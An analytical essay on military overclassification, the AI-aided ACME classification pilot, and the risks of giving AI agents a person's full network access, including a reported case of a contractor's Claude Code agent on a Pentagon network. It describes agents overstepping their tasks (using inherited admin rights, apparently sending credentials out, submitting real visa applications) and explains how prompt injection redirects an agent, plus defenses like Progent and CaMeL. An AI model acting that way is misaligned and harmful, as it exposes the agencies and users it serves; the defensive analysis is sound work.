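The Brennan Center lists other causes, including the pressure of other work and the wish to hide misconduct. Overclassification does not need bad motives, however. Let *s* be the chance that a fact really is secret, *C* the penalty the engineer expects for marking a secret too low, and *D* the penalty for marking a harmless fact too high. She will mark the fact secret if

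*s* × *C* > (1 − *s*) × *D*.

If *C* is 100 and *D* is 1, both invented values, the engineer will classify a fact whenever *s* is above about 1 percent. But classifying a harmless fact also hurts colleagues who could have used it. If that harm is 20, an official who counted it would classify only when *s* was above about 17 percent. The engineer will therefore overclassify the facts between 1 and 17 percent, at least 83 percent of which are harmless.

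### How much is overclassified?

Officials' estimates of overclassification are high but rough. At a House hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that about half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Both relied on experience rather than a sample. Kean also read the material after the attacks, and some of it had probably been more sensitive when it was classified.

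In 2006, after agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives, ISOO sampled 1,353 of them. It found that 24 percent clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12 percent were questionable. This is better evidence, but it concerns older records that agencies had picked out as sensitive, so the rate for new documents could be quite different. A 2010 law required inspectors general to evaluate classification in their own agencies. Those evaluations can reveal bad markings and poor training, but they do not provide a rate of overclassification for the whole government.

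Reviews of classification guides provide indirect evidence. *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (Price, 2012) reports that agencies canceled or consolidated 869 of 3,103 guides, or 28 percent, in the first government-wide review. ClearanceJobs (2016) reported that the Pentagon eliminated about 20 percent of its guides outside compartmented programs. FAS's *DoD Reports "Impressive Strides" in Updating Classification* gives an interim count, in which the Navy had canceled 237 of its 820 guides and the Army only 21 of 363. FAS cautioned that some of the canceled guides were no longer in use, so canceling them may have changed nothing.

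The review may still have helped. FAS's *Secrecy System to Undergo “Thoughtful Scrutiny”* partly credits it for the record low in reported original classification decisions in 2014. But fewer original decisions do not necessarily mean fewer secret documents. In fiscal 2016, original decisions fell by 27 percent while derivative ones rose by 5 percent.

Overclassification is clearly common, but the evidence does not support any particular percentage. Even the counts are questionable, since by fiscal 2018 the Information Security Oversight Office was planning a multi-year reform of how it collected them.

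### From wrong labels to general exemptions

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart warned that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because careless or cynical people will disregard the system. A maintenance officer who waits a month for ten secret files, and finds nothing sensitive in eight of them, learns not to put much trust in the label. Next time she may ask for the whole archive. Her commander, who has had the same experience, agrees to an exemption that also covers the files that are truly sensitive.

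An AI agent can speed this up. If an agent cannot predict parts shortages because half the repair records are wrongly marked secret, its builders will ask to run it at the secret level. That is easier than correcting thousands of markings, but it may let the agent read whatever else is stored there. Wrong labels could plausibly lead to broad access in this way, although there is little public evidence of how often users ask for exemptions for this reason.

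Overclassification is a reason to correct wrong labels. If Kean's estimate held for an archive of 1,000 secret files, opening the archive to everyone would release 750 harmless files and expose 250 real secrets. Correcting the labels would release the same 750 files without exposing the secrets.

This reply is right in principle, but correcting labels has been very slow. In Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024), John Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, said he worried about overclassification that "hampers our ability to get work done". He expected that moving some special access programs down to ordinary top secret would ease communication within the Pentagon and eventually allow more sharing with allies. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in December 2024 that no weapon system had completed the process nearly a year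 after the Pentagon approved a policy to loosen secrecy around space programs.

Someone who needs a file this month cannot wait for that. Cheap and accurate relabeling would therefore remove one of the better excuses for broad access, but it would not settle who should read the files that remain secret. When Obama ordered a review of overclassification in 2009, FAS objected that he had not also asked what role need to know should have on a network.

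### The Feinberg memorandum

In his memorandum, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems" and trap data in separate programs. He says they also delay the release of information and erode public trust in the department. His remedy is the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which he describes as a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force created.

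ExecutiveGov reports that Feinberg made the Secretary of the Air Force the executive agent, the official who runs the project for the whole department. The secretary has 180 days, until April 3, 2027, to begin a small-scale deployment. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the work, and the chief information officer helps with cybersecurity and expanding the system. If the pilot meets its goals, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published those goals.

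It is unclear how much of ACME already existed. On August 28, the Air Force had asked companies for information about tools that could do the job and given them a week to reply, according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. The Air Force called the project "ACME/Battering Ram" in its request. Beauchamp said in 2025 that Battering Ram, which digitizes paper guides, was still under construction. He wanted the resulting database to state the conditions under which each piece of information is unclassified, secret or top secret.

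The Air Force made a broader request, for a system to manage classification from the first decision through declassification so that the military could share data quickly enough to be useful in operations. Lawrence reports that, in its notice, the Air Force blamed the existing manual process for high error rates and frequent overclassification by hundreds of officials, and cited a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. One person reading a page a minute would need about 1,170 working years to read them all.

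By November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) had reported a rollout and linked it to ACME. The Pentagon does not appear to have released any results.

#### A reference or a decision-maker?

A "single, digital authoritative reference" could be a database of officials' decisions. The engineer would look up the radar's range and find the general's ruling and its conditions. This would be a clear improvement over contradictory guides. If two programs had classified the same fact differently, the people running them would also learn of each other's decisions.

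The phrase could also describe a system that makes the decisions itself. Feinberg cannot authorize that under the Obama administration's order, which defines an original classification authority as an individual with written authorization. But ACME could come close to it in practice if the software proposes hundreds of rulings a day and a busy official approves them all.

Earlier plans were more explicit about the human role. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on declassification, told the President in *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) that the existing systems were outdated. It imagined a tool that would compare a new record with earlier ones and suggest a marking. If the writer disagreed, security staff and original classification authorities would decide, and the tool would learn from the result. In 2018 the Pentagon sought similar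 software that would automatically redact documents for readers who could see only part of them, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018). But the user would "ultimately define" the marking, according to the request quoted in The Register's *I see you're trying to leak a file!* (2018).

### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification and help information reach those who need it, including allies who now wait for it. Better labels would also make other software safer. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force is prioritizing automated multi-level security, in which one system shows different data to users with different clearances. Such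 a system will show a secret to the wrong person if the label is too low.

Wallin's main worry was that AI could also misclassify information faster than people do, and that nobody would notice before it was shared. If the general's ruling on the radar is wrong in ACME, it will be wrong in every document that relies on it. People make scattered mistakes, so they will usually get some copies right.

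Scattered mistakes can be better or worse than consistent ones, depending on whether they mark information too high or too low. Suppose 100 documents mention the radar's range, and each author independently has a 1 percent chance of marking it too low. The chance that at least one copy ends up on a less protected network is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent, and a spy may need only one. If a tool gets 1 percent of facts wrong but treats each fact the same way everywhere, it has a 99 percent chance of protecting the range in all 100 documents. Consistency therefore helps to keep secrets, but if the tool marks the range too low, a spy could find it in any of the 100 documents.

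Consistent marking, however, makes overclassification harder to work around. When people mark inconsistently, a colleague who needs a harmless fact can often find a copy that someone has marked correctly. If ACME wrongly marks the fact secret, every copy is restricted. An authoritative system also makes it harder to object, because the engineer can no longer cite a conflicting guide. ACME therefore needs a quick way for users to challenge a ruling, and a record of which documents relied on it, so that all of them can be corrected.

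### What a fair test would measure

A single accuracy score would be misleading. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, of which 100 are really secret, and applies the same penalties as earlier, 100 for marking a secret document too low and 20 for marking a harmless one too high.

| Invented tool | Secrets marked too low | Harmless documents marked secret | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
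| Marks everything secret | 0 | 900 | 10% | 18,000 |
| Marks nothing secret | 100 | 0 | 90% | 10,000 |
| Weighs each document | 2 | 90 | 90.8% | 2,000 |

The last two tools are almost equally accurate, but one of them exposes every secret, so the pilot should count the two kinds of error separately.

It also needs a trustworthy answer key, and the existing markings are not reliable enough to serve as one. If officials overclassified half the test documents, a tool that copied their habits would get a perfect score against those markings. A panel should mark the documents without seeing the old markings or the tool's. Its members should include people who use the information as well as those who protect it. ISOO took a similar view of the guide reviews, telling agencies that a review by the original classification authority alone "is not sufficient", according to FAS's *ISOO Spurs Agencies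 to Perform Classification Review*. Panel members will sometimes disagree, and how often they do limits how precisely anyone can score the tool.

Automated marking should be compared with how employees mark documents now. Doris Tung, a Navy contracting official who ran a 2022 prize competition for similar software, said that "everyone is making their own decisions" about marking sensitive unclassified documents, which fall into more than 120 categories. In Federal News Network's *A new challenge to automate one of the most tedious jobs in government* (2022), she suggested that classified documents were easier to mark. A tool that marks classified documents well may therefore do badly on sensitive unclassified ones.

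The test should compare employees working alone, the tool working alone, and employees working with the tool. Testers could plant wrong suggestions and count how many the employees catch. If employees catch few, human approval adds little protection.

As with the 30-day target for new models, a short test cannot rule out rare mistakes. Even 10,000 pages without a serious error would be consistent with an error rate of almost 3 in 10,000, enough to wrongly release about 42,000 pages from the backlog. Wallin questioned how short the pilot seemed, and six months gives experts little time to mark that many pages by hand. Testers can use the time better by including many examples of the most dangerous material. The Army singles out nuclear weapons data for this kind of attention in a request, reproduced by BidNet Direct, for AI that would make initial declassification decisions. The panel should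 also review some batches of pages together, because declassified facts can reveal a secret when combined.

Finally, the pilot should track whether files reach more of the people who need them, and whether requests for general exemptions fall. The Air Force developed ACME and is running the pilot, so someone else should choose the test documents and score the results. ISOO would be a good choice, since it did much the same work by hand in 2006.

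## What happens when an agent gets a person's full access

Correct labels and careful approvals protect very little if an employee gives an agent a password. On October 29, 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had done this on a Pentagon network. The contractor connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a system that several intelligence agencies use. According to a summary of the report, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), the agent ran on the network for two months and appears to have sent login details and a map of the network to an outside website.

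### What WIRED's sources say

The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and held controlled unclassified information. The contractor wanted to automate writing code and setting up cloud servers. The contractor's account had administrative rights, so the agent had them too. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), this also let the agent bypass the security controls of the normal login process.

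| | What WIRED's sources say | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent used the contractor's own login | Whether any official approved it |
| Data | The agent appears to have sent the login, passwords and a map of NIPRNet | Whether anyone outside used them |
| Website | NIST had flagged it as high risk, because a flaw could let attackers steer a coding agent | Which site it was, and whether attackers used the flaw |
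| Response | Someone identified the agent after two months and fixed the vulnerability | Who found it, and what else the Pentagon did |
| Reporting | Accenture did not at first tell the government | Whether the rule on reporting within 72 hours applied |

Accenture says the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit." IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that the company did not name the investigators or say whether it denies that the connection and data transfer happened. The Pentagon declined to comment on its networks. The public account therefore rests on unnamed sources cited by one magazine, WIRED. Their specific details make the connection plausible, but the claim that data left the network is weaker, because WIRED reported only that this "appears" to have happened.

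It is also unclear whether the Pentagon still allowed any use of Claude at the time. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026, and Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. WIRED reported only that the incident happened earlier in the year. But permission to use Claude on an approved system would hardly have covered a contractor's personal account.

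WIRED found no sign that hackers had reached a classified system. An intruder could still use a map of NIPRNet to pick targets, and Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that unclassified details can together reveal a secret. He was also concerned about the code. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks, so a malicious program could behave normally during testing and then do harm on a classified network, even if the agent had no access to that network. Nobody has reported that this happened here.

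If the report is right, one contractor made a decision that belongs to an authorizing official. The decision saved the contractor some work and exposed the agencies that used the system to the risk. Matt Triner, who runs a Washington IT consultancy, told WIRED that such an incident would have to be reported, but contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. Accenture holds nearly $605 million in Pentagon contracts. Jack Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet partly because they feared an overreaction, and a company with that much at stake has a stronger reason to stay silent.

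### Two users behind one login

A network grants permissions to an account. After login, it treats every command from that account as the account holder's, whether a person typed it or a program sent it. An agent with an employee's login can therefore do everything the employee can do on the network, including actions unrelated to its task. The login does not give the agent the training, nondisclosure agreement or fear of prison that restrain the employee.

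Sharing access also makes the records less useful. In FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, explains that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system without showing who was responsible. The employee may have done it, the agent may have followed an instruction, or the agent may have found an unexpected route to its goal. If the supply clerk has shared his login with an agent and his account deletes 400 records, investigators cannot tell from the log whether to discipline him or repair the software. A dishonest clerk could also steal files and blame the agent, so monitoring would deter people less. Giving agents separate identities, as the intelligence agencies are planning to do, would fix this part of the problem.

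#### How a planted sentence redirects an agent

Prompt injection makes an inherited login much more dangerous, because it lets a stranger use the employee's permissions without ever learning the password. An attack has four steps:

1. An attacker puts an instruction into a web page, an email or a comment in some code.
2. The agent opens that material for an ordinary reason, such as looking up how to fix an error.
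3. The model treats the attacker's sentence as if the user had written it.
4. The model requests an action that serves the attacker, and the software carries it out with the user's permissions.

The access controls do not block the last step. The employee is allowed to open the file and to send data to the internet, so the network allows the agent to do both.

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an early version of this problem. A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write usage statistics into a protected folder that also held the company's billing records. A user without permission to change those records asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite them. The compiler held permissions from two sources and had no way to determine which to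 use for a request. An agent with an employee's login has the same weakness, except that anyone whose text it reads can make the request.

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an agent is open to data theft by this route when it can access private data, read text that outsiders can write, and send data out. The contractor's agent could reportedly do all three. Taking away any one of these abilities blocks the theft, so an agency can remove the one that the agent's task needs least. A coding agent could work from an approved copy of the documentation instead of the open internet. An agent that summarizes news could read anything on the web but no internal files.

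A classified network with no connection to the internet removes most of the third element. This protects against foreign thieves, but not against a leak inside the network. A sentence planted in a captured document could still lead an agent to copy a report into a folder that thousands of cleared people can open.

#### Agents that strayed without an attacker

Agents can also go beyond their task when nobody has attacked them. *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* (TecnoAndroid) reports that Anthropic's agents were supposed to fill in a test copy of a government form but instead submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and reported no damage to its systems. That summer, a large group of OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *US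 senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a November letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Narrow permissions also limit the damage in these cases, because they work regardless of why the agent strayed.

### What officials advise

On May 1, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026) named privilege escalation, in which a program gains more power than anyone meant to give it, among the main risks. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance is 30 pages long, makes more than 100 recommendations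 and treats excessive access as one of five categories of risk.

In their guidance on agentic AI, cybersecurity agencies tell organizations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk tasks. They warn that lapses in managing privileges can change a faulty agent's impact "from minor to catastrophic", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. They say organizations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature.

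This cautious guidance is very hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January memorandum, which ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, signed the guidance on the same day that the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified networks. The guidance can't settle the conflict because it is only advisory, while Hegseth's memorandum is an order. But the guidance does cover defense systems, so an authorizing official who wants to attach conditions to an agent could cite it. The version on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's website, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), mentions the defense sector in its first sentence.

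Following the advice requires knowing what each agent can reach. Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope argues that few agencies could produce a list of this access on demand. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, he describes "authority drift", in which an agent takes on the access of each system it connects to, developers add tools to solve immediate problems, and nobody narrows permissions that were made broad because that was quicker to set up.

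In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA added ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). If WIRED's sources are right, the Accenture case involved failures in both detection, which took two months, and reporting. A voluntary practice would do little to prevent the reporting failure, because the company had a financial reason to stay silent.

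#### "I would not want to give an agent my privileges"

At a Washington conference on October 21, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." He thought today's models were too immature for that access unless an agency had analyzed its networks and had a very good system for managing risk. MeriTalk (2026) reported that he also doubted whether a person could stay involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict what tools can do, monitor them continuously, and have them report back. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed, saying that a human always has to be in the loop.

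Rojas has the better argument about routine work. A reviewer who approves hundreds of small steps a day will soon approve them without reading, so the agency pays for review that gives little protection. Narrow permissions limit the agent even when nobody is watching. But they cannot replace a reviewer when a permitted action is irreversible, such as releasing a report to an ally.

Company executives gave similar advice at a Virginia event on December 2. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio said agencies should authorize an agent's connections one by one and block all others. MeriTalk also quotes his warning not to rely on instructions to the AI as guardrails. John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT called for "zero persistent anything", meaning an agent gets permissions for a task and loses them when the task ends. These speakers sell security products or services and benefit when agencies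 worry about agents, but Rojas and the agencies behind the May guidance reached much the same conclusion without that commercial interest.

### What narrower access costs

Advocates of broad access can accept all of this and still argue that a restricted agent gets much less done, and that the lost work matters more than a rare attack. Researchers have measured part of that loss by giving agents the same tasks with and without limits and then attacking them.

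Many of these tests use AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Its 97 tasks, such as paying a bill that arrived by email, take place in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts. Each of its 629 security cases combines a task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads. Researchers count how many tasks the agent completes and how often it does what the attacker wanted.

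The simplest limit in the 2024 paper was a tool filter. Before reading any outside material, the agent picks the tools its task requires, and the software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarize an inbox would keep the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from more than half to under 8 percent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The filter did not help in the 17 percent of cases where the task needed the same tools as the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the tool for sending money, so an attacker could still get it to send money to a thief.

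*Progent* (2025), by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, addresses that weakness by limiting how an agent may use each tool. A policy might let it send money only to listed accounts. Ordinary software checks every request against the policy, so persuasive wording cannot get a forbidden request approved. In the first version of the paper, the method cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from about 41 percent to about 2 percent with little loss of useful work. Someone has to write the policies, though, so the researchers also had a language model draft them from the user's request and update them during the task. This saves labor but brings back some dependence on a model's judgment.

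CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, goes further by separating planning from reading (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfill it. A second model reads the outside material and extracts facts, such as an address, but has no tools. The software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block an attempt to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. In the paper's revised results, the CaMeL agent completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with a provable guarantee of security, while an agent without the defense completed 84 percent. The CaMeL agent also had to process nearly three times as much text.

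| Limit | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter (2024) | About the same | From more than half to under 8% |
| Progent (2025) | About the same | From about 41% to about 2% |
| CaMeL (2025) | From 84% to 77% | Blocked by design where its policies apply |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models. All of the models are more than a year old, and the percentages would differ with current ones. The attacks may also have been too easy to defend against. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of those defenses. But they mainly tested defenses that train or instruct a model to ignore attacks, or that use a filter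 to spot them. Attackers have a harder time getting around limits on an agent's permissions, because those limits don't depend on the model resisting the attack. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at the October conference.

#### When the limits are worth it

CaMeL's result gives a rough idea of the price. Let *c* be the share of tasks lost to the limits, *r* the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, *a* the chance that an attack on an unrestricted agent succeeds, and *L* the loss, measured in completed tasks. If the limits stop essentially every attack, they are worth having when

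*r* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

With CaMeL, *c* is 0.07. Suppose that *a* is 0.4, close to Progent's starting point, and that one task in 10,000 (an invented figure) contains an attack. The limits are then worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than 1,750 completed tasks do good. The harm from an attack on an agent that formats staff papers may fall below that threshold. For an agent with administrative rights over a system that several intelligence agencies share, the harm is far above it, since one stolen set of passwords could set the agencies' work back by years. With the tool filter or Progent, where *c* was close to zero, almost any risk of attack justifies the limits.

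For tasks like these, an agent does not need all of its user's powers. The studies provide much less evidence on whether it needs to *see* everything, because the limits they test mostly restrict what an agent may do with information. The AgentDojo agent, for example, can usually still read the whole inbox.

### Does more material make better answers?

AI models can give worse answers when they read more. For *Context Rot* (2025), Kelly Hong and colleagues at Chroma, which makes search databases for AI, tested 18 models. In one experiment, the models answered questions about earlier conversations using either the full record, which averaged about 113,000 tokens (word fragments), or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. They answered better with only the relevant parts. Chroma benefits from this finding because its product picks out relevant passages.

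Researchers without that interest found something similar. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues lengthened the input for math, question-answering and coding problems. Performance fell by 14 to 85 percent, even when the models could recite the relevant evidence perfectly. It also fell when the added material was blank space, so distraction cannot fully explain the drop.

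The evidence is mixed. Florin Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that adding random documents sometimes improved a model's answers, but adding documents that resembled the question without containing the answer made them worse. The second result matters more for intelligence work, where a search for one smuggler will turn up many reports about other smugglers. Newer models also handle long inputs better, so the losses in accuracy may have shrunk.

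These experiments are evidence against loading an entire archive into a model, but they don't show that an agent should lack permission to search the archive. An agent can have access to a million reports and open only six. Whether it opens the right six depends on how good the search is, and narrowing the archive helps only if whoever narrowed it knew what the question would require. People who argue that agents must see everything are therefore confusing permission to search for a record with having read it, and so are people who argue that clutter proves the need for tight permissions.

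### Temporary permissions

An agent's access can be limited to fewer records or to a shorter time. Suppose an employee's account can open 60 databases, and an agent holds that access all year. The agent has 60 × 8,760, or 525,600, database-hours of access. If it performs 200 tasks a year, each needing three databases for two hours, it needs only 1,200 database-hours, less than a quarter of 1 percent of what it has. These figures are invented, but few employees use most of their access at any given moment.

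Limiting how long an agent has access and limiting what it can reach protect against different things. A short time limit makes a stolen login worthless sooner. In August 2025, attackers stole the digital keys of Drift, Salesloft's AI sales agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. Kovalsky writes that the keys carried broad access that the organizations rarely reviewed. Keys that expired after each task would have given the attackers much less time. But a time limit does little against prompt injection, which happens while the agent is working and its permissions are valid. In that case, only a limit on what the agent can reach reduces the damage.

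The practical advantage of standing access is that nobody has to grant it again. Temporary access needs a system that issues permissions in seconds, and rules for which permissions each task should get. For a task that an office repeats every day, somebody can write the rule once. The helicopter agent can get access to the repair records for three types of helicopter every Monday and lose it an hour later. The secure arrangement has to be nearly as convenient as the insecure one, because if employees have to fill in a form each time, some will hand over their own login, as the Accenture contractor reportedly did.

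Organizations also need a way to cut off an agent in the middle of a task. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate said at the December event that people who investigate alerts may be too slow to prevent a theft, and that his company is developing an automatic kill switch. For critical systems, he would let organizations keep a person in the decision, because a false alarm could shut down something people depend on.

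### Investigations that nobody can plan

The tests don't cover the work for which officials most want broad access. AgentDojo's tasks have known answers, and most of them need tools that someone could list at the start. The freighter investigation led to the Treasury inquiry only after three searches, but a tool filter would have had to choose which tools to allow before the first search.

CaMeL has particular trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", where the data determine the next action, because its planning model never sees outside material. Its security comes from the same restriction. An open-ended investigation is useful because the agent chooses its next step based on what it reads, and prompt injection works for the same reason. More careful engineering can reduce this conflict between usefulness and security, but probably cannot remove it.

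One compromise is to give the agent broad read access but limit what else it can do. On a closed network, the freighter agent could search many collections but could not send messages, change records or write anywhere except the analyst's screen. Someone who planted an instruction could then mislead the analyst but could not easily steal anything. This deals with the security problem but not the older one, because the analyst may still see reports for which she has no need to know.

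Or the agent could ask for each new set of records when it finds a reason to. Software could approve requests for less sensitive records at once, and a steward could decide on the rest. The main drawback would be delay. If three stewards in a row each took the ten business days that Directive 501 allows, the agent would wait six weeks. The steward would also learn from the request whom the analyst is investigating, which may itself be sensitive. And an attacker could plant a sentence that prompts the agent to request the records the attacker wants and give a plausible reason, so the steward would need to see where the agent got the idea.

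Agencies have thousands of closed investigations in which they know which records mattered, and they could use a sample of these to compare the arrangements. They could run an agent on each case once with standing access to everything, once with a fixed library, and once with permissions it must request as it works. Testers would count how often it reached the right answer, how many collections it opened without needing them, and how long it waited. The sample should include failures, such as the 2009 airliner plot, as well as successes, because an investigation that people solved with the access they had will make wider access look unnecessary. Testers should also plant false instructions in some of the files and compare how much the agent could give away under each arrangement.
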